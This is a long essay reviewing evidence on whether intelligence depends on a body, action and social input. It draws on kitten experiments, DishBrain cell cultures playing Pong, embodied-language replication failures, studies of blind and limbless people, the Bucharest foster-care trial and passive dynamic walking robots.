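The psychologist Richard Walk, who had helped to invent the visual cliff, accepted that active kittens did better than passive ones. His own data from the 1960s showed a significant difference on the initial test at 27 days. But in 1988 Walk, Shepherd and Miller reported experiments in which they held dark-reared kittens still and gave them interesting moving things to watch. These kittens also came to avoid the deep side of the cliff, although they had never walked about in the light. Walk and his colleagues proposed that depth perception depends on attention, which usually accompanies self-movement, rather than on the movement itself.

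A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and Gower makes attention less convincing as a full explanation. Each kitten walked with one eye covered and rode passively with the other covered. When the researchers tested the eyes separately, the kitten could guide its movements with the eye it had used while walking but not with the other. General sleepiness or weakness cannot explain this difference, since both eyes belonged to the same animal. But the kitten could still have been more alert while walking, so the experiment does not rule out attention altogether.

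The two explanations may be hard to separate because moving changes what an animal attends to. In *Effects of Independent Locomotion on Attentional Behavior in Infants* (2017), Muscalu, Pena-Shaff and colleagues gave babies control of a robotic device that let them move around on their own. Using it changed how long the babies looked at things, which the researchers tentatively attributed to better self-regulation. If that is right, an experimenter who gives a baby or a kitten control over its movement may also be improving its attention.

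On balance, Walk's result weakens the claim that kittens must move themselves to learn about depth. It does much less to weaken the claim that they must move themselves to learn to aim a paw, because kittens can't learn where their own paws will land by watching a toy.

### Neurons that control their own input

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, asked whether control over input matters even to a single layer of brain cells. They grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, with around 800,000 cells on each mouse chip. Two of the ten authors, including Kagan, worked at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that develops such devices. The team connected the system, which they called DishBrain, to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which a player slides a paddle to hit a ball.

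The loop works as follows:

1. Eight electrodes stimulate one region of the culture. Which electrodes are active, and how fast they pulse, indicates where the ball is.
2. The computer reads the cells' activity in other regions. More activity in one set moves the paddle up, and more in another moves it down.
3. If the paddle hits the ball, all the electrodes deliver the same brief, regular burst, and the game continues.
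4. If it misses, the cells receive four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarts in a random direction.

No one rewards the cells with food or a pleasure chemical. Kagan and colleagues based the design on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist and co-author Karl Friston. According to the theory, living systems act to keep their sensations predictable. A culture should therefore settle into activity that avoids misses, because misses bring noise.

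The first main experiment had 399 twenty-minute sessions. Both mouse and human cultures hit the ball more times in a row during the last fifteen minutes than during the first five, and in those last fifteen minutes they outperformed every control. The controls, none of which improved, were chips with no cells, living cultures that received no information about the ball, and a computer simulation that moved the paddle at random.

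The human cultures, however, began worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The mouse cultures ended up missing the opening serve about as often as the empty chips did. The 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so they amount to far fewer than 239 independent tests.

The second experiment is more directly relevant to action. Across 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues kept signaling the ball's position to the cultures but varied what happened after a miss.

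| Condition | What followed a miss | Did rallies lengthen during a session? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a restart | Yes |
| Silent | A pause with no stimulation, then a restart | No significant change, but later play was better than with no feedback |
| No feedback | The ball bounced and carried on as if nothing had happened | No |

In the no-feedback condition, the cells received steady information about the ball, but their paddle movements did not change that information, and the cells did not learn. Kagan and colleagues conclude that information alone is not enough and that learning requires a closed loop, in which a system's actions change its later input.

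This conclusion goes slightly too far, because the conditions also differed in electrical stimulation. A culture in the stimulus condition received four seconds of noise after each miss, while a culture without feedback received none. Noise may change neurons whether or not they caused it. The obvious control, similar to the gondola experiment, would be to record everything that one culture receives while it plays and deliver the same pulses to a second culture that controls nothing. If only the first improved, its control over the game would have to be the reason. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the difference in stimulation and suggest testing cultures with stimulation disconnected from the game.

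The cultures improved within sessions, but they also seemed to lose whatever they had learned by the next day. Kagan and colleagues think this is unsurprising because, they say, cells from the cortex are not specialised for long-term memory.

Ma and Narayanan use "embodiment" to mean that a system has an inside and an outside and gets feedback on how its actions affect the outside. A program that edits files would qualify. Under this definition, a cell culture playing a simulated game acts in a digital environment, even though the cells are physical. If the result holds up, it supports the need for an environment that responds, but provides little evidence about whether a body is needed.

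### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title and conclusion called the cells' behaviour sentient, and thirty researchers objected. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended the scientific community's negative reaction as legitimate. They were mainly concerned about the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior".

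Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, that they had meant "sentience" in a modest sense. Their original paper had defined it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not mention feelings. They also pointed out that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage. They conceded that their introduction had omitted relevant earlier work, citing lack of space, and recommended that future papers include glossaries.

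The critics have the better case about the word "sentience". Most readers take it to mean the capacity to feel, and a technical definition in the paper does not change what the title suggests to them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 paper on machine consciousness, avoids the term because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. But the choice of word does not affect whether the cultures improved at Pong. When the Pong paper came out, the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, circulated comments from an expert who called the work "super cool" and described the behaviour as simple circuit responses.

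The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because researchers had been connecting cultured neurons to simulated bodies for years. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes how Steve Potter's group used a culture to control a simulated animal and how Thomas DeMarse and colleagues used one to steer a simulated aircraft. Potter's group later connected cultures to robots.

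### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

The most useful follow-up used brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced in February that its researchers had trained mouse organoids on the cart-pole problem, which requires pushing a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The success rate was 4.5 per cent when training signals were chosen at random and 46 per cent when a program chose them according to how the organoid was performing.

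This comparison avoids one problem with the Pong study, since both groups received training pulses and differed in how those pulses were chosen. But the program that chose the pulses was also learning, so some of the improvement may have come from the program getting better at finding pulses that push the tissue into useful activity. It is hard to say how much of the skill lay in the organoid. The learning also seems to be short-lived. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, the neurobiologist Lena Smirnova, who studies organoids at Johns Hopkins University, described the short-term memory as a good step towards long-term learning.

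Cortical Labs has since moved on to Doom, a 1990s shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze, using a newer chip with about 200,000 human neurons. At first the cells' character walked into walls and shot at them, but later it aimed at enemies more often, according to Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026). The company's researchers train the cells by monitoring their activity and adjusting the input, but the results are not yet consistent. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the cells play better than a system that fires at random but still lose a lot. This comparison is a much weaker test than the Pong experiment, which compared cultures with and without feedback.

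The field has not settled the question about feedback either. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs, but it uses the DishBrain system, so it is not an independent replication. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, published by another group in October 2026, describes organoids that received touch signals from a sensor moving over Braille letters but had no control over the sensor. The researchers write that they would need closed-loop experiments to establish whether feedback makes organoids adapt.

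### Opening a drawer and reading about it

The kittens and the cultures had to learn to control something. A bolder claim is that people use the systems that control their bodies even when they sit still and think. If so, someone who reads "open the drawer" understands it partly by preparing to pull.

In *Grounding Language in Action* (2002), Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. To answer yes, people had to move a hand either towards their body or away from it. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Open the drawer", and others movement away, such as "Close the drawer". People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect.

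The effect appeared even for sentences in which nothing physical moves, such as one about Liz telling you a story. It disappeared when people already had a finger on each button and did not need to move. The movement itself therefore seemed to matter, and the position of the correct answer did not cause the effect.

Even if the effect is real, preparing to pull may be either part of understanding the sentence or a result of understanding it. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza compared the second possibility to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but didn't need to salivate to recognise it.

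Richard Morey, Kaschak, Glenberg and many others (2022) then put the effect to its most demanding test, a replication in 18 laboratories. They registered the methods and analysis in advance, so nobody could choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Kaschak and Glenberg, who discovered the effect, helped to design the study and signed the report, so the failure is hard to blame on hostile or careless experimenters.

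The replication by 18 laboratories should count for more than the meta-analysis by Winter and colleagues (2022), which found a small average effect across the published experiments. An average of published results is too high if successful experiments are more likely to be published, and the 18 laboratories avoided this problem by committing themselves to report whatever they found. Defenders of the effect can still point out that the replication covered only one version of the task. Borreggine and Kaschak had found in 2006 that the effect appeared when people learned which way to move as the sentence began, but not when they learned this after it had ended.

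Defenders also reply that the theory never depended on one effect. Using a different method, Glenberg, Sato and Cattaneo (2008) had people move 600 beans by hand, one at a time, either towards or away from their body. Afterwards, people were slower to judge sentences that described transfer in the direction they had just practised. This suggests that tiring or changing the movement system affects comprehension. However, no one has put this experiment through a test as demanding as the one the original effect failed.

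### Stimulating the movement areas

Researchers can also interfere with the brain directly through transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that alters activity in the area beneath it. Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues (2005) applied pulses to the areas that control the arm or the leg while twelve people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the arm area made people relatively faster with arm words such as "pick", and stimulating the leg area did the same for leg words such as "kick".

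Changing a brain area's activity gives better evidence than a brain scan, which can only record that the area is active while someone reads. If the change alters how quickly people recognise particular words, the area must affect recognition in some way. But recognising a word slightly sooner does not show that people depend on that area to understand it.

The main worry is selective publication. Solana and Santiago (2022) gathered 43 studies in which researchers stimulated movement areas of the brain during the comprehension of action language, and analysed their p-values. Most of the studies reported support for the embodied view. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

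If an effect doesn't exist, all p-values are equally likely, so a fifth of those below 0.05 should also be below 0.01. That share rises to about three quarters if the effect exists and each study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Many results just under 0.05 are therefore a warning sign that researchers ran many analyses, or many studies, and reported only the significant results. Solana and Santiago found that the pattern of p-values did not establish a real effect beyond reasonable doubt.

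They also estimated that the studies had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size in question. At that rate, 43 studies should produce at most about 13 successes even if the effect is real, so it is implausible that most of them would succeed. Their further tests also pointed to publication bias.

This does not prove that the movement areas contribute nothing, since weak studies would give inconsistent results even if the effect were real. But Solana and a larger group later ran a stronger experiment, with methods registered in advance. They used repeated magnetic pulses to disrupt the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. They then asked people whether a phrase such as "turning off the light" was closer in meaning to flipping a switch or to going to sleep. The disruption did not change the answers, and the data were strong evidence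 against an effect.

Some defenders of the theory now hold that the brain uses its movement areas flexibly, when a task requires picturing an action in detail, and that the relevant areas may lie in front of the primary motor cortex. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because almost any failure to find the effect could be attributed to the wrong task or the wrong area. Defenders would have a stronger position if they said in advance which tasks should show the effect.

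If the flexible version is right, movement areas in the human brain may help people understand some sentences faster or in more detail. But a reader without those areas, or a system that never had them, might still understand the sentences.

### Whether another route would work

The kitten experiments remain the best evidence here that acting matters for calibration, such as learning how far to reach, where to put a paw and which way to step. But the kittens in the gondola lost their usual source of information and got no substitute, so the experiments can't show that a learner with another source, such as descriptions or diagrams, would also fail.

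Held and Hein had run into the same problem in a 1958 experiment with people. They asked volunteers to look at one hand through a prism, a wedge of glass that made the hand appear to one side of its true position. Some volunteers moved the hand themselves, some let a machine move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the prism when they later pointed at a target, so self-movement seemed essential.

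In 1963, Hans Wallach and colleagues found that people also adapted to prisms while standing still and looking at their own legs. The participants could feel where their legs were but saw them somewhere else, and this conflict was enough for them to adapt. Self-movement had been one good source of information about the error in the earlier experiment, where the volunteers lacked a clear alternative.

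Wallach's volunteers still had bodies, and their sense of where their legs were came from a lifetime of using them. Laboratory experiments can rarely remove that history, so people born without limbs or sight provide a different kind of test. A machine might have other sources of knowledge, such as records of what happened when someone else acted. Finding out whether it can learn cause and effect from these sources requires experiments on machines.

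## People with unusual bodies or upbringings

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke argued that explanation could never make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had never seen a marigold might learn to call it yellow but think that "yellow" described how the petals felt. Locke's example was hypothetical, but psychologists have since studied the question in real people. Unlike Wallach's volunteers, someone who has never seen, or never had hands, cannot draw on earlier years of seeing or grasping.

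### Colour and appearance without sight

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants read animal names in print or Braille, ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

The groups largely agreed on size, shape and texture, but much less on colour. Fifteen of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people in the matched group ranked elephants as larger than rhinos. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of white animals (polar bears, sheep, swans) and a pile of pink ones (pigs and flamingos), but the blind group's piles had no such pattern. Blind people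 also knew more about groups of animals than about individual kinds. Like the sighted, they ranked elephants and giraffes as taller than lions, but only the sighted consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. If they relied on remembering what sighted people tell them, they should do best on colour, which is the easiest feature to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent. Yet the blind group differed most from the sighted group on colour. Knowing that a swan is a bird lets someone infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is white.

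The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most mammals do. Most sighted people chose the parrot as the odd one out in shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, while most blind people chose the giraffe. Reasoning was sometimes more accurate than sight. Of the blind participants, 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while 75 per cent of the sighted said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

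The gap on colour has other possible explanations. Locke thought that a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, and Kim and colleagues accept that their data cannot fully exclude this. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued in a 2019 reply to the study, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that what sighted people say is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, the blind participants may have lacked the information rather than the ability to use it.

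In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted adults what colours things are and why. Only half of the 20 blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with practically all of the 19 sighted ones (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is almost the reverse of what Locke expected.

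However, blind people do share some arbitrary associations with sighted people. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

To measure how much seeing adds, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in the later study *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects are likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual. Asked why, one sighted person mentioned the books at home, while one blind person explained that colours attract a child's attention. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's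 at 0.59. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Language therefore carries much of this information, but sighted people still agreed with one another more closely.

The brain also seems to store knowledge from these two routes differently. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* reports that when sighted people recall the colour of a rose, they use some of the areas that respond when they see colours. For *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang and colleagues (2020) scanned blind and sighted people. They found that some areas supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. They infer that the brain stores such knowledge in two forms, one derived from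 the senses and the other from language and reasoning. If they are right, sight shapes how sighted people normally store knowledge of colour, but a person can know a good deal about colour without seeing it.

Blind people's knowledge also reflects what they can touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people conveyed words by gesture alone. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to then trace its shape.

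Blind people's brains may also compensate for the missing sense. The back of the brain normally processes vision, but in people born blind it responds to language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this extra capacity might explain reports that blind people are better at understanding difficult sentences. People born blind therefore differ from sighted people in more than the lack of visual input. Their brains adapted throughout childhood, and an AI system trained without images may or may not be able to adapt in the same way.

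### Missing limbs and paralysed muscles

According to motor simulation theories, people recognise an action by covertly imitating it. Someone who sees a friend wave, for example, would recognise the wave by activating their own motor commands for waving. A related idea is that readers prepare to pull when they read "open the drawer". People born without arms offer a good test of motor simulation because they have never made the movements they would need to imitate.

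*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) describes tests on five people born without upper limbs. The participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip began at a third of a second and grew longer in small steps, to measure how much a person had to see to recognize the action. All five did as well as people with arms. In a harder test, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots at the main joints. Three of the five had particular trouble with arm actions in this test, but the other two did not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone can be enough to recognize actions, even from very poor images.

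Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about the dots. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) reports on three more participants and compares all eight with 27 people who had arms. Again, the two groups needed about the same amount of film to recognise mimed actions. With the dots, the seven participants who had legs typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions, while the comparison group recognised 14. On leg actions, the seven scored 18 and the comparison group 17. The eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. But the participants recognised nearly all the same arm actions when a visible actor mimed them, so the actions were familiar enough.

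Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think covert imitation is a backup for difficult cases. It may help an observer hold a movement in mind for longer, as repeating a phone number under one's breath helps one remember it. Someone who can't imitate the movement would have to identify it before the image fades.

The eight people described as "without upper limbs" varied widely. Three had no arms or hands, several had short arms or a few fingers, and one had fully working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and so may have had more relevant experience of movement than that description implies. But one of the original five had neither arms nor hands and recognised the mimed actions normally, so the main result doesn't depend on the people who had some part of an arm or hand.

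A single case also casts doubt on a common way of detecting motor simulation. When people decide whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the posture would be awkward to adopt. Researchers have usually taken this delay as evidence that people imagine moving their own hand into position. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without upper limbs who had never felt a phantom hand. He was as fast and accurate as other people, and the same awkward postures slowed him down. The delay can therefore occur in someone who has never had a hand to move.

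Similarly, some people born with facial paralysis recognise facial expressions as efficiently as anyone else. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* calls this an "existence proof" and adds that other people may still use simulation.

Walking also appears to be unnecessary, at least for learning language. Spinal muscular atrophy destroys the nerve cells that control muscles but largely spares sensation and thought, and children with the intermediate form learn to sit but never walk unaided. Sieratzki and Woll (2002) reported in *Toddling into Language* that the early language of these children was ahead of the usual timetable. One plausible reason is that a child who can't fetch a toy has more to gain from asking for it. The disease is rare, which limits the size of such studies. These children can also still look around, use their hands and get a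 response from their parents. Unlike Held and Hein's passive kittens, which could not change what they saw by walking, a child in a wheelchair can change a great deal by speaking.

All the people in these studies had bodies and several working senses. The evidence therefore suggests that intelligence doesn't require sight, hands or walking, but it doesn't show whether a mind could do without all of them at once. These people also shared a language with those around them, which allowed a blind participant to learn what stop signs are for. To find out how much depends on this social environment, researchers have to study children who had too little of it.

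### The Bucharest trial

Depriving children of company for an experiment would be unethical, but at the start of this century Romania was already raising many abandoned children in institutions, where a few carers looked after large groups and small children spent long hours in their cots. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, American and Romanian researchers selected 136 of these children, aged from about six months to two and a half years, and randomly assigned half of them to foster families. Romania had very few foster families, so the project recruited and supported its own. The other children stayed in institutional care, but the researchers let them leave if a family became available.

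*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson and colleagues, 2007) gives average scores from a test of general development at 42 months and an IQ test at 54 months. The wider population averages about 100 on both tests.

| Group | Score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Foster care, all ages | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Foster care from before 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
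| Foster care from 18 to 24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Foster care from 24 to 30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Foster care from after 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 |

The gap of about eight points between foster care and institutional care is the most reliable result, because Nelson and colleagues assigned the children at random. They compared the children by their original group, even though some in the institutional group had since moved to families, so the gap may be an underestimate.

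The findings on age are less certain. Children who moved before their second birthday did better than those who moved later, which suggests that an early period is especially important. But age at the move was not randomly assigned, the groups were small, and children who moved earlier had also spent less time in an institution. The comparison with children who had never been in an institution has a similar weakness, since their families may have differed in many other ways. If that comparison is taken at face value, foster care closed only about a fifth of the 36-point gap at 54 months.

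The trial shows that young children's upbringing affects their intelligence, but it doesn't isolate contact with other people as the cause. A child who moved to a family got more conversation and affection, and probably also more toys, more freedom to crawl about and more varied things to look at. Some of these changes involve physical activity as much as social contact. Neglect might also lower a child's IQ either by withholding information the child needs or by damaging the growing brain through stress. Only the first explanation would suggest that part of intelligence comes from other people.

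### Schooling and test scores

School provides a clearer case of learning from others, because almost all the children in studies of schooling have families and adequate food. The difficulty is that cleverer children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison exaggerates what school does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and included only studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

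1. Some compared people who had scored equally well on an earlier test but then had different amounts of schooling. An extra year went with a gain of about 1.2 IQ points.
2. Some used changes in the law that forced pupils to stay at school longer. The gain was about 2.1 points a year.
3. Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. The gain was about 5.2 points.

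The third figure is probably larger because the researchers tested those children while they were still at school, so it is weaker evidence of lasting effects. But researchers found a gain with all three methods, and few other influences on intelligence have such strong evidence.

It is less clear which abilities schooling improves. An IQ score combines tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and other skills, and school might raise several of them without improving a person's ability to learn something new. An earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues of people tested in childhood and old age supported this explanation. Multiplying the gain per year also cannot give the IQ of a person who never went to school, since the studies mostly compare people with slightly different amounts of schooling. These studies do establish that similar brains perform better after more teaching. This supports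 a modest version of Chollet's view that much of our intelligence is in our civilisation, but it does not imply that a better brain would gain nothing from the same teaching.

### Toddlers and apes

Finding out what the brain contributes requires comparing different brains. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing suitable tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

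On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young humans start out much better at learning from others, rather than more intelligent in general, and then gain their other cognitive advantages through culture.

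One objection is that the experimenters were human, so the children, unlike the chimpanzees, were learning from their own species, which could have widened the gap on the social tasks. The children were also very young, and a human advantage in physical reasoning might take longer to appear.

The brain still matters even if Herrmann and colleagues are right. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua in their home for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned some household skills faster than the boy but never learned to speak. One chimpanzee is weak evidence, and her vocal tract was a handicap, but apes that were later taught sign language also fell far short of human children. Apes can't gain much from a human environment because they lack something that children have. If the human advantage began with an improvement in learning from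 others, then a change to one component had enormous effects once there was something to learn.

### Feral children

In his 2017 essay, Chollet appeals to the more extreme case of children who grow up in the wild. He writes that they "become effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation. He concedes that the evidence is scarce, and it is also poor.

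The first problem is that no one knows what the children were like before they were isolated. Victor, who emerged from the woods in Aveyron, France, around 1800, never learned to speak more than a few words despite years of teaching. His teacher, Jean Itard, blamed isolation, but the physician Philippe Pinel thought Victor had been disabled from the start. If parents were more likely to abandon children with disabilities, many feral children would have developed unusually even in a loving home.

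Some of the stories may also be false. The best-known account of children raised by wolves is about Amala and Kamala, two girls in 1920s India. It depends largely on the diary of the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later investigators have accused him of inventing much of it.

Genie's case is much better documented. Her father kept her confined and almost silent until she was 13, beat her, fed her badly and restrained her so that she could hardly move. After her rescue in the United States in 1970, she learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Her case fits the idea that children must learn a first language early, but she had lacked proper food, safety, movement and company at the same time, so we can't tell which of these did the damage. The Bucharest trial had less dramatic results, but it is far better evidence than any of these stories because it had a comparison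 group and random assignment.

### Inputs that evolution could take for granted

MIRI argues that even if children do need company to develop normal intelligence, this may be only because human children have always had it. Vitamin C shows how such a dependence can arise. Most mammals make their own, but our ancestors ate so much fruit that losing the ability did them no harm. People now get scurvy without vitamin C in their food, but that doesn't mean no animal can make it.

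MIRI applies the same reasoning to sight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light in childhood. But if one child in ten had always grown up in darkness, natural selection would probably have produced a workaround, such as having the eye send simple made-up shapes to the brain. Something like this happens on a small scale before a young mammal opens its eyes, when waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina and help wire up the visual system.

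We cannot tell from children's dependence on company how much information other people supply, since a small but essential signal would produce the same dependence as a large one. Even if evolution could not have removed this dependence, an engineer might be able to. No animal has evolved steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful steps leads to them, but people build with steel and wheels.

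The reply leaves open whether a designed system could do without the input, and it works better for some inputs than for others. Humans evolved with faces, voices and daylight around them, but most people had no schools until the last two centuries. Children benefit from arithmetic lessons because the lessons teach methods that took many people a long time to discover, not because children evolved to need lessons. An engineer might build a learner that needs no affection, but it would still have to learn long division from a textbook or through a great many attempts of its own.

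## Robots and simulated creatures

Engineers can run experiments on robots that would be unethical to run on children. They can change either the body or the controller while keeping the other the same, and measure the effect. Some of the most instructive machines have no controller.

### Walking down a slope without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) analyses two-legged machines that walk down a shallow slope powered only by gravity. McGeer's interest began with a toy that walks down ramps by rocking from side to side to lift its feet.

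McGeer starts with something simpler, a wagon wheel without its rim, which rolls by tipping from one spoke to the next. At each impact the wheel loses a fixed fraction of its speed, so on level ground it soon stops. On a slope, gravity speeds it up again between impacts. Let Ω be the speed of rotation at the start of a step, c the amount that the descent adds to Ω², and η the fraction of the speed that survives an impact. The next step then starts with

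Ω²(next) = η²(Ω² + c)

The wheel's speed stays the same from step to step when Ω² = η²c/(1 − η²). If η is 0.8 and c is 9, in arbitrary units, the steady value of Ω² is 16. A wheel that starts too fast or too slow moves toward this value, although nothing measures its speed. If Ω² starts at 25, it drops to about 21.8, 19.7 and 18.4 over the next three steps. If it starts at 9, it rises to about 11.5, 13.1 and 14.2.

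A walking machine does much the same with two legs:

1. The supporting leg tips forward over its foot like an upside-down pendulum.
2. The other leg swings forward from the hip like an ordinary pendulum.
3. The swinging foot lands in front. The impact uses up some energy, and the legs swap roles.
4. The drop in height over the step makes up for that loss, so the next step starts as the last one did.

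The swing of the legs also sets the rhythm of the walk. In McGeer's idealised model, a step takes about 65 per cent as long as one full swing of the free leg, whatever the length of the step. His test machine walked at 0.46 metres per second down a slope of 2.5 per cent. By his calculations, a small error in its speed shrank by about 30 per cent with every step.

The test machine's stiff legs would have stubbed their toes, so McGeer added tiny motors to lift the feet. These wasted about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself used only about 0.2. He calculated that free-swinging knees could replace the motors. The machine also fell over if someone stood it upright and let go, and shifting the legs' centres of mass by a few millimetres made it noticeably harder or easier to start. McGeer had solved much of the control problem in advance by choosing the right shapes and weights.

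People do not walk quite like this. McGeer timed himself and found that his steps took only 36 to 39 per cent as long as his leg's natural swing, which suggests that his muscles were driving the leg forward rather than letting it swing freely.

### The energy cost of walking

Passive walkers can't cross level ground because gravity supplies no energy there. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) added small power sources to three such designs, built at Cornell, Delft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Cornell robot pushes itself only with its ankles. When one foot lands, a spring extends the other ankle, and a small motor then rewinds the spring.

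Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance. Collins and colleagues compared the Cornell robot with people and ASIMO, a Honda humanoid whose motors control every joint all the time.

| Walker | Cost of transport, all energy | Cost of transport, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell biped | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
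| ASIMO (estimate) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

ASIMO therefore used about 16 times as much energy as the Cornell robot for its weight. This figure is rough because nobody measured ASIMO's energy use directly. Collins, Ruina and colleagues derived it in an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), from the robot's weight, battery capacity and reported speed, and guessed that half of the electricity became mechanical work. Even an error of a factor of two would leave a large gap.

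A body that simplifies control for one task may help little with another. The Cornell robot's controller has 68 lines of code and receives about 20 bits of information per step, but the robot can only walk forward, whereas ASIMO could also turn, climb stairs and shake hands. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) report in *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* that the robot walked successfully on about 30 per cent of attempts when best tuned, and that roughly one part broke per day of testing.

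A passive design doesn't guarantee low energy use. The MIT robot had a total cost of transport of 10.5, about three times the estimate for ASIMO, because it was light and slow and carried a powerful computer. Its purpose was to test learning. It began with settings that made it imitate the passive walker it was based on, then made small random changes to 35 parameters and kept track of which changes improved its walking. It learned to walk on level ground in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, without practice in simulation.

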